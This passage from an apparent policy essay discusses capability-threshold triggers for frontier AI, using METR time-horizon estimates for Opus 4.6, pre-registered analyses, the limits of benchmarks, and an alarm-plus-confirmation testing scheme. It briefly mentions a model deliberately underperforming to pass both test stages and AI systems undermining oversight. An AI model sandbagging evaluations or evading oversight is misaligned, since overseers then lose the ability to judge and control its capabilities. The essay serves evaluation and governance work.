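The trigger should also specify the analysis. Using only METR's private tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which delays the expected crossing of 40 hours by almost three months at the faster rate. Almost all of the difference comes from high scores on a few RE-Bench tasks. When METR asked about them, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Both versions are defensible, so someone who chose between them after seeing the results could decide whether the trigger fired.

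The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before a test to prevent this. It warns that testers often discover flaws only during the test, so a trigger also needs a procedure for corrections. A sensible procedure would let an independent reviewer correct clear errors, such as METR's regularisation mistake, but leave other choices unchanged until the next planned revision. Precautions that require few resources could stay in place while the reviewer decides.

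### Showing that a model is below the threshold

Developers often justify a release by showing that a model can't do something dangerous, and some evaluators argue that they are running out of tests that can show this. Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's tasks. It also reached the maximum on tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of risk for earlier models. Anthropic instead relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The evaluators who argue this expect that by mid-2027, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

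By a rough calculation, a new test with 50 unrelated 40-hour tasks could just about distinguish a model like Opus 4.6 from one exactly at the threshold. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 would succeed at about a third of these tasks and the threshold model at half, giving expected scores of about 17 and 25. Chance typically moves a score by three or four. Having two people attempt each task would probably cost more than a million dollars.

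Governments and large AI companies can afford that. Time limits them more than money. Testers have to write the tasks, find experts with a spare week and check the results, and a model may pass the threshold before they finish. But for a level trigger, the test only has to work around 40 hours, so testers don't have to cover the whole range from seconds to months. They could start building the test while models are still at ten hours.

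A failed test is also weaker evidence of what a model can do than a successful one, because the testers may have used the wrong tools or prompts. Users often find better techniques in the months after a release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

Another proposal is to test models on unsolved problems. Nobody has to write an answer in advance, and the model can't have memorised one. Once someone publishes a solution, though, later models may have trained on it. Testers can avoid this by giving several old and new models the same fresh problems at the same time.

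Unsolved problems are more useful for raising an alarm than for giving reassurance. Solving one shows remarkable ability, but a model that fails may still be dangerous, since hacking a company or planning an attack may be far easier than proving a famous conjecture. Unsolved problems also have no human completion time, so nobody can say whether a given one is above or below the 40-hour threshold.

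Better tests can't clear a model that has passed the danger threshold, because an accurate test would show that it had. This is a good reason to require developers to act when they can't show that a model is below the threshold. Otherwise, they could carry on as before whenever they lacked a suitable test.

### An alarm followed by a confirmation

Using a general measure as an alarm and a test of the particular danger as confirmation can limit both kinds of mistake. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice among developers, who use quick indicators, such as benchmarks or perplexity, to pick out models that need closer study. Comparing a model with earlier ones this way takes days. Developers may then test whether the model can provide a specific ability that experts think attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as by helping a beginner carry out laboratory procedures.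 This testing takes up to a couple of weeks. If the model can provide that ability, they may simulate much of the attack from start to finish.

Suppose the alarm catches 95% of dangerous models but also goes off for 40% of safe ones, and the confirming test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If their errors are unrelated, requiring both to flag a model cuts false alarms from 40% to 4% but raises the share of dangerous models missed from 5% to 14.5%. The alarm should therefore be very sensitive, and Frontier Model Forum says developers may deliberately include too many models at this stage. The alarm alone should also be enough to start precautions that require few resources.

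The benefit is smaller if both tests fail for the same reason. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on tests could get through both stages undetected. The Frontier Model Forum recommends further testing when a score is unexpectedly low as well as when it is high.

The confirming test doesn't have to be a benchmark. Hong describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own work. The two models at the top of Epoch's general index still fell short of the standard for an employee, which is an example of an alarm without confirmation. For the automation of AI research, Chan and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, cases of AI systems undermining oversight, and the share of research spending that goes on computing and other capital. They would be especially concerned if a company were using AI for more high-stakes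 decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research. Some of this evidence is commercially sensitive, so they suggest that companies could share it only with auditors or government officials.

For the 40-hour example, assume that the response takes six months. The alarm could go off when the central estimate reaches 13 hours or the upper end reaches 40, whichever comes first. With Opus 4.6, the upper end would have set it off in February 2026. Developers would then begin the cheapest security work and have two weeks to test the model for the danger in question, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network. If the test confirmed the danger, or if nobody produced a result in time, the full response would begin. If the test did not find the danger, the expensive measures could wait until the next major model or for 3.6 months, by which time the horizon would probably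 have doubled.
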